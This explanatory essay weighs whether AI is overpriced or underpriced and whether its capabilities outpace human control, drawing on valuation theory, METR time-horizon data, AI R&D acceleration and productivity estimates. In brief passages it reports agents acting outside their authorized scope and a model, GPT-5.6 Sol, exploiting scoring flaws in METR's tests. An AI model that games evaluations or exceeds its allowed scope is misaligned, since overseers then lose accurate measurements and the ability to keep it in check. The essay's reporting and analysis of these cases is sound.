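# Is AI overhyped or undervalued, and does it outrun human control? The debate over the pace of capability gains

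## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Since chatbots based on language models came into wide use at the end of 2022, economists, investors and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have disagreed about how much the technology is worth and whether people can keep control of it. Some think AI is overhyped, meaning that companies and commentators overstate how capable or consequential it will turn out to be. Others think that most people, perhaps including investors, still underrate it. Many who study its risks are more concerned with its pace than its value, and worry that companies are learning to build these systems faster than anyone is learning to supervise them.

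These positions rest on three claims that public argument often conflates. The first is that AI capabilities are growing faster than people think. The second is that AI assets, such as shares in chip makers or stakes in AI companies, are underpriced or overpriced. The third is that human control of AI is falling behind. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

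### Language models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate, summarize or answer questions. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. During pre-training, the stage that takes the most computing power, the program repeatedly predicts what comes next in an immense collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for answers that people prefer or that can be verified, as in mathematics and code. Because programmers don't write the resulting skills by hand, even developers often find it hard to predict which ones a new model will have, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*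 (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

The model is only part of what customers buy. GPT-5 is a model from the American company OpenAI, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer. They do better on hard problems in mathematics and programming, but each answer takes more computing and so costs more to produce.

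An agent is a language model that takes many steps by itself with tools such as a browser or a command line. Software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, gives it a goal, then carries out each action the model proposes and returns the result, until the task ends or something stops it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds no widely accepted definition and builds on a proposal to treat agency as a spectrum with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Two surveys that count firms "using agents" may therefore be counting different things. Agents matter to both disputes because a system that works without a person at every step can save more labour but also leaves people less opportunity to intervene before a mistake does harm.

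Researchers measure capability mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred science questions with known answers or bugs in real software that the system must fix. Capability here means what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A score can mislead if the test questions were in the training data or if the tasks are tidier than real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between performance in tests and usefulness or risk in practice. It also describes capabilities as "jagged", because the same system can solve a difficult problem and fail at an easy one.

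A few dates recur in the debate. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, released ChatGPT in November 2022 and followed it with GPT-4 in March 2023. The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Agents such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code became ordinary commercial products in 2025. More capable agents came in 2026, when some of them acted outside the scope their developers had set.

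### What each claim compares

The claim that AI capabilities grow "faster than people think" compares the measured pace of progress with somebody's expectation of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes such a claim when it concludes that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated. Testing it requires forecasts that experts wrote down in advance. It also matters whose expectations are used, because academic researchers, the general public and fund managers may all have expected different things. If fund managers correctly expected rapid progress, AI stocks may not be undervalued, even if the progress surprises everyone else.

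The control claim also compares two rates. Control here means people's ability to keep an AI system within its authorized scope, notice when it leaves that scope, and stop or correct it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the safety report, stated the claim in its usual form in a press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). He called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place a critical challenge. High capability alone does not establish that gap. A chess program can beat every human player and pose no control problem, because it can only propose moves. A moderately capable agent with a company's passwords may do considerable damage before anyone notices.

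The price claim has caused the most confusion, largely because of the word "bubble". Built In's *Don't Mistake AI Hype for a Bubble*, a trade-press article, takes the word to suggest that the technology lacks real value, and responds by pointing to its progress. The word has a narrower meaning in finance. Ben Charoenwong, a professor of finance at INSEAD, defines a bubble in INSEAD Knowledge's *Are We in an AI Bubble?* as prices above what future fundamentals can realistically deliver. By that definition, AI shares can be in a bubble even if the technology is as good as its admirers say. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took this position when he told journalists that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time (Fortune, 2025).

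### What a share price depends on

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, whether the company pays them out as dividends or reinvests them to earn more. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, because the owner has to wait for it and it may never come. Investors allow for this with a discount rate, the yearly return they require for waiting and for bearing the risk. At a discount rate of 5%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 now; at 10% it is worth about $39. The value of the share is the sum of all the expected payments, each discounted for its distance:

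V = P₁/(1 + r) + P₂/(1 + r)² + P₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here P₁, P₂ and so on are the payments expected in each year, and r is the discount rate. Economists call the sum the present value. If the payments grow forever at a constant rate g, and g is smaller than r, the formula simplifies to V = P₁/(r − g). A company expected to pay $1 a share next year, with growth of 3% and a discount rate of 8%, is worth $20 a share. If expected growth rises to 5%, the value rises to about $33. If growth stays at 3% but the discount rate rises to 9%, the value falls to about $17. Small changes in beliefs about the distant future change the price a lot, which is why the shares of a company with a new technology can double or halve without any change in what the technology does.

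Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, split an observed price into this fundamental value and a bubble component, which is whatever remains. The bubble component can persist even among clear-headed investors, because a buyer who knows that a share costs more than its profits justify may hold it anyway, expecting to sell it for more. In the simplest models, the bubble component has to grow at the required rate of return for as long as it survives. Wang and Chen also object to treating "AI" as a single asset. Chips, cloud services, data centers, language models and the applications built on them have different customers and different costs, so one layer can be overpriced while another is not.

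### The internet in 2000

The internet did become central to the economy, through search, online retail and cloud computing, but many of the internet companies that investors bought in the late 1990s were, as Wang and Chen put it, dramatically overvalued relative to the cash they eventually produced. A common measure of valuation is the forward price-to-earnings ratio, the share price divided by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months. According to the technology news site The Next Web, the ratio at the peak was about 50 for the technology sector and about 200 for Cisco, which made network equipment. Under the formula above, with a discount rate of 8%, a ratio of 200 requires earnings to grow by 7.5% a year forever, even on the generous assumption that the company could pay out all its profit and still expand. At that pace, the company would eventually outgrow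 the economy. Many of the most expensive shares of the period had no such ratio because the companies were losing money.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus has offered an explanation in which investors could have been right about the technology. He asked how much of the benefit of an innovation its makers keep as profit beyond the normal return on investment and risk. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), summarizes his example, in which computers, software and telecommunications make up 5% of the American economy and their productivity growth jumps after 1995 from 5% to 15% a year. Society would have gained about $75 billion in each of the first years. If the companies could keep 90% of that gain, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise in the value of their shares between 1995 and 2000. If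 they kept only the proportion that Nordhaus estimated for American business since the war, their value should have risen by about $400 billion.

*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) calls this mistake the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learned to make gold from lead would grow rich only until others copied the recipe and gold became cheap. The calculation rests on assumed growth rates and cannot show what buyers were thinking in 1999, but it does show how investors could correctly foresee a technological boom and still overpay for it by a factor of fifteen.

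### A capable system that earns little

The same reasoning applies where nobody has overpaid yet. Suppose a company builds a model that can draft a contract for $1 of computing, and a client would pay $100 for that contract. If the company is the only seller, it can charge nearly $100. If three rivals release equally good models, each has reason to undercut the others until the price approaches $1, and the client keeps nearly $99. The model's benchmark scores and the quality of its contracts are the same in both cases, but with competition the makers earn little more than their costs.

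Nordhaus's estimate suggests that the second case is more typical. He estimates that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations. Their share was about 7% in the first year, then fell by a fifth each year as patents expired and imitators entered the market. One way to imitate a language model is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the stronger model's answers. Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as spending huge sums on training to stay ahead of cheaper alternatives.

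The 2.2% figure is an average, however, and the share that producers keep varies by industry. The NBER summary contrasts pharmaceuticals, where strong patents let producers keep a large part of the gain, with weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and the benefit goes to users. Lin Shen, another of the finance professors in the INSEAD Knowledge article, expects AI to reward a few winners, because distribution, private data and a following among software developers can reinforce one another. And 2.2% of a very large gain may still be a great deal of money. The example shows only that a technology can be very capable without earning its maker a matching profit, so evidence that a model is remarkable is not enough to show that its maker's shares are undervalued.

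### What the efficient-market hypothesis claims

Anyone who calls AI underpriced or overpriced disagrees with the people buying and selling at today's price. The efficient-market hypothesis, most associated with Eugene Fama, holds that asset prices reflect all available information, which is a reason to hesitate before making either claim. *Trendspotting in asset markets* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2013) explains that if investors could foresee that a share would gain a lot over the next year, they would buy it at once, raising the price until the opportunity was gone. Only news, which nobody can predict, would then move the price, so no investor should expect to beat the market consistently without taking more risk.

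The hypothesis allows prices to turn out wrong. Suppose a share in an AI company will be worth $1,000 if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the best available evidence gives success one chance in ten. Leaving discounting aside, $100 is a sensible price, but afterwards it will look either ten times too low or far too high. Here, "underpriced" and "overpriced" are judgments of this kind, made in hindsight from the returns that later arrive. It is much harder to show that someone could have known beforehand. A person who argues that AI shares are cheap because capabilities are growing fast has to show that investors do not already know about that growth.

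Economists disagree about how far the efficient-market hypothesis holds. Robert Shiller showed in 1981 that share prices swing much more than companies' later dividends could explain, at least if the discount rate is constant. Lars Peter Hansen then found that a standard model in which the discount rate varies with people's consumption did not explain the swings either. Some economists conclude that investors' fear of risk varies more than the model allows, and others that investors make mistakes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences did not settle the question when it gave Fama, Hansen and Shiller the 2013 economics prize jointly. The dispute is hard to resolve partly because showing that a price is wrong requires a theory of the right return for the risk, so a failed test may mean that either the price or the theory is wrong. If an AI share looks too expensive, it may be overpriced, or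 the analyst may have missed a source of growth.

When some investors make mistakes, better-informed ones often cannot trade on a large enough scale to correct them. To bet against a share, a trader usually borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. If the price rises first, the losses can exhaust the trader's credit before the forecast comes true. Wang and Chen note that optimists can set the price when pessimists cannot fully act on their view.

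### Why the market and the commentators can err in opposite directions

Commentary can overrate a technology while the market undervalues it, or the reverse. A market price reflects discounted expected profits and is influenced most by the people who trade the most money, whereas commentary is mostly about the technology and is influenced most by the people who attract the most attention. In 1999, a columnist could underrate the internet by dismissing it as a fad on the same day that an investor overpaid for an internet company. The opposite can happen with AI. Executives may overhype their products by promising more than the products will do in the next two years, while investors who have grown wary of such promises price the shares below what later profits justify. After the sell-off in technology shares in autumn 2026, NDTV Profit's *Is Wall Street Underpricing AI Now?* (2026) raised that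 possibility about a sector in which others had long seen a bubble.

A correct forecast about AI can also be a poor guide to investment because of timing. A commentator may be right that AI will transform office work by 2040, but a shareholder who paid a price that assumed this would happen by 2030 may still lose money. At a discount rate of 8%, a ten-year delay cuts the present value of a given profit by more than half.

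The dispute over price is therefore about whether capability leads to output, output to profit, and profit to a higher price. Capability leads to output only when firms use a system and it can handle tasks less orderly than a test. AI companies profit from that output only to the extent that competition and running costs leave them a share of it. Their profit justifies a higher price only if it exceeds what investors have already assumed. Control also depends on capability, as well as on what permissions people give a system, how closely they watch it and whether they can stop it. A serious failure of control could affect the price too, by interrupting the work and revenue on which it depends.

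## How fast capabilities are growing

Benchmark scores show that AI is improving but give little idea of what a system could do at work. In 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed a measure that is easier to picture, based on how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks a model can complete. AI researchers and Wall Street investors both study METR's chart of the results closely, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, so the market has probably noticed the trend. It is less clear how far the trend applies to ordinary work.

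### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that three people complete in two, four and eight hours counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it estimates the length.

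A model then attempts every task six times, working as an agent. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which here falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the fit uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from eight to sixteen. One way to write the curve is:

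p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 16 hours and k equal to 1, the model should succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. When METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can tell in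 advance which tasks suit the model will get much better results than a 50% success rate.

### From four minutes to a working week

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five values below come from that release, so they predate METR's 3 March 2026 correction of an error in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) is the source for the Claude Opus 4.6 value, which Lee took from METR's page a month after the correction. Lee rounds GPT-5's horizon to three hours, compared with a little over three and a half in the January release.

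| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | before |
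| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range | after |

On 20 November 2026, METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and uses a revised set of tasks. Some of the new tasks take people far longer than those in the original set, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the main result, which is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate,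 April's horizon of 16 hours would have reached about 42 hours, close to a working week, by September, when OpenAI released Astra. This agreement is encouraging, though the two measurements used different tasks and 16 hours was only a lower bound.

### Why the doubling times differ

Estimates of the doubling time based on METR's data range from 89 days to about seven months, partly because they start in different years. In the January release, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. If progress did speed up around 2024, the average since 2019 understates the recent pace. But a later start leaves fewer models for estimating the trend, so one unusual result can shift the estimate.

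The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although the models were the same. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of task difficulty. The 89-day figure also predates the March correction. A doubling time of about four months, close to METR's November result, is the more defensible figure for recent progress.

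Differences in doubling time produce widely different projections within two years. If a model's horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches 1,024 hours (16 × 2⁶) after two years, or about half a working year. Doubling every seven months gives about 170 hours, roughly a month of work, and doubling every 89 days gives about 4,700 hours, more than two working years. All three calculations start from the same model and assume a steady trend. Several published forecasts use this kind of arithmetic.

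### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons are measured mainly on software tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks if the sets overlap enough. A high score on a hard benchmark raises a model's index more than a high score on an easy one, and the series can continue when Epoch replaces old benchmarks with harder ones.

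According to Epoch, the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A point has no meaning by itself, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points. At that rate, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points to one every 3.7 months, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

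The match with METR's recent figures is only partly independent confirmation, because the rule comes from METR's measurements and both measures depend on tasks with checkable answers. The ECI is still useful for testing whether an apparent jump is real. When Claude Mythos Preview seemed to go beyond METR's chart in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was not far off the ECI trend.

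### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve so much of it that it can no longer measure how good they are. METR's task collection came close to saturating within months of being expanded. On 29 January 2026, METR announced that the collection had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. By 8 May, it had added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

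METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't in order to locate the model's limit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which is why its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artifact. The human timings are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest.

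The scaffolding, often called a harness, can also change a result. In January METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models in both. On the older tasks, OpenAI o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes in Vivaria to 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The confidence intervals overlap widely, but METR found statistically significant differences in task scores for o3 and GPT-4o. These effects matter when two companies compare new models, but they are small beside the roughly 200-fold growth in horizon from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6.

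Cheating caused a much larger problem in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited flaws in the tests so often that the result depended on how METR scored those runs. Metavert reports about 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considered none of these values a robust measurement. At a doubling time of four months, the gap between the lowest and highest values equals about a year and a half of progress.

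### From tidy tasks to research work

Marcus also objects that success half the time is a low bar. Models are far from exhausting METR's task collection if they must succeed 80% or 95% of the time, and reliability has been a persistent weakness of language models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on the older tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Fitting the formula above to those two numbers gives a k of about 0.58 and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, though this last figure is an extrapolation and should not be taken literally. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones. It does find that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so low reliability today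 is compatible with fast improvement.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are unrealistic and its human comparison group is small and biased. Much of his case on realism comes from limitations METR itself lists: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

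These objections make it unsafe to convert a time horizon into a share of jobs, but they do not account for the growth, since an unrealistic test can still register real improvement. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

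Judgment seems to be one of AI models' weaker areas. In November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains models on verifiable rewards, has improved their coding and mathematics, but developers have more trouble applying it where success is hard to define or slow to appear, such as in choosing a research direction.

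OpenAI's measurements of its own staff's work come closer to ordinary conditions. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

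Naam reads OpenAI's data as evidence that the famous charts mislead. He calculates that the real task length at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. An estimate derived from ECI scores would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a specialist who knows the project may need as little as a tenth of the time. That tenfold difference, the upper end of the estimates, would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

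The growth implied by OpenAI's percentages also depends on the level of reliability required. If each band of tasks is represented by its geometric midpoint, the logistic formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because it uses only two data points for each month, but it suggests that an optimist could accurately say that agents became able to finish many more long tasks, and a sceptic that the length of task researchers could confidently hand over barely changed.

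Even these figures depend on which tasks researchers gave to agents, as well as on the models' ability. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed their choice of tasks as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if researchers handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to choose tasks that suit agents.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI), capabilities could grow faster than past trends imply. This matters for control because each faster round leaves people less time to verify a new model before it helps build the next, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

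AI developers behave as though the tools are valuable. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, up 62% from September. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

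However, spending and lines of code measure activity, and staff are poor judges of their own speed. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

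A more controlled experiment produced modest results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models an already highly optimized version of the speedrun and up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain. The agents were cheaper than people only for small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best agent. The experiment tested one narrow problem where people had already found the easy gains, and newer models may do better.

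The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews there. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Their main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is higher than the earlier figure of 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR also included unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

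This estimate depends on several choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The estimate also depends on the date of the supposed break. When Anthropic fitted its index around Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, later growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the break was placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it was placed one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast.

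The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and everything else 0.2. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended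 the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Anthropic plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report in August, it said AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and one of its leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 by METR's calculation. METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. After METR published its assessment, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, in a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's own estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, so neither Anthropic's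 August statement nor Cotra's view is certain.

Even if the pace of progress doubled, it might not keep accelerating. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build. If each generation halves the time needed for the next, the build times are 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, and any number of generations fits within 24 months. But if the remaining problems become harder at the same rate as the tools improve, every generation still takes 12 months. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would hold Anthropic back within a year, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it may have missed a bottleneck. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might soon change.

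## Whether capability becomes economic output

According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He expects its capabilities to keep growing very rapidly, but thinks it will add only modestly to total economic growth in the medium term. A reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the economy's work AI will take over, how soon, and how far the remaining work will hold back growth.

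### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate is that of the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as drafting a letter or fitting a pipe, and applies a result called Hulten's theorem. When a task becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by roughly the task's share of the economy times the proportional saving. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) and software cuts its cost by a quarter, the economy can produce about 0.5% more with the same workers and machines. For AI as a whole, this gives:

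productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimates that the tasks AI could make substantially quicker account for 19.9% of GDP. He assumes that using AI will be profitable in 23% of them within ten years, so it affects 4.6% of the economy. In two experiments, one with customer service staff and one with professional writers, AI raised productivity by an average of 27%. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the total cost saving is 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

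Acemoglu suspects that even 0.7% is too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. When he allows for harder tasks, his estimate falls to about 0.5%. He forecasts a larger gain in GDP, 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because cheaper production also encourages firms to invest.

With 20% of tasks and an average saving of 30%, the same formula gives 6% over ten years, or nearly 0.6 percentage points a year. That is more than eight times Acemoglu's result. The larger share of tasks multiplies his figure by about 4.3 and the larger saving by about 2, so the share of tasks matters more. Both assumptions are demanding, though not absurd. To reach 20%, AI would have to be profitable in practically every task on Acemoglu's own list of exposed tasks. Labour is only 57% of total costs, so an average saving of 30% would require cutting labour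 costs by more than half. One experiment with programmers found a gain of about 56%, but on a single, narrowly defined task.

### The case for larger inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula and changed three of the four inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
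| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

Their best argument is that Acemoglu underestimates how often AI will be profitable. His 23% comes from a study of computer vision that estimated how often American firms would benefit from the technology at current costs. Keeping that figure for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as one estimate of the recent trend suggests, the same study implies that AI will be profitable in about half of the exposed tasks within a decade. Changing this input alone would raise Acemoglu's result to about 1.5%.

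The 60% figure for exposure is less secure. It comes from a study of the abilities people use in their jobs, not the tasks they perform, and Aghion and Bunel assume that it is close to the exposed tasks' share of GDP. A task-based study found 18.5% for advanced countries, close to Acemoglu's figure. In their main case, Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.68 points of extra productivity growth a year. The estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points when they use the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for every input.

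They also compare AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by about 0.8 points during the American information technology boom that began in the mid-1990s. Gains larger than Acemoglu's estimate have therefore happened before, but that doesn't show that AI will produce similar ones. In both cases, growth slowed again once the technology had spread.

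Most other estimates from related methods fall between these two or slightly above them. *Miracle or Myth?*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, with larger gains in labour productivity. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic applied Acemoglu's framework to data on how people use its Claude models and got 0.7 to 1.8 points. These data come from people who chose to use Claude, presumably for tasks that suit it, so they may overstate the saving on exposed work elsewhere in the economy.

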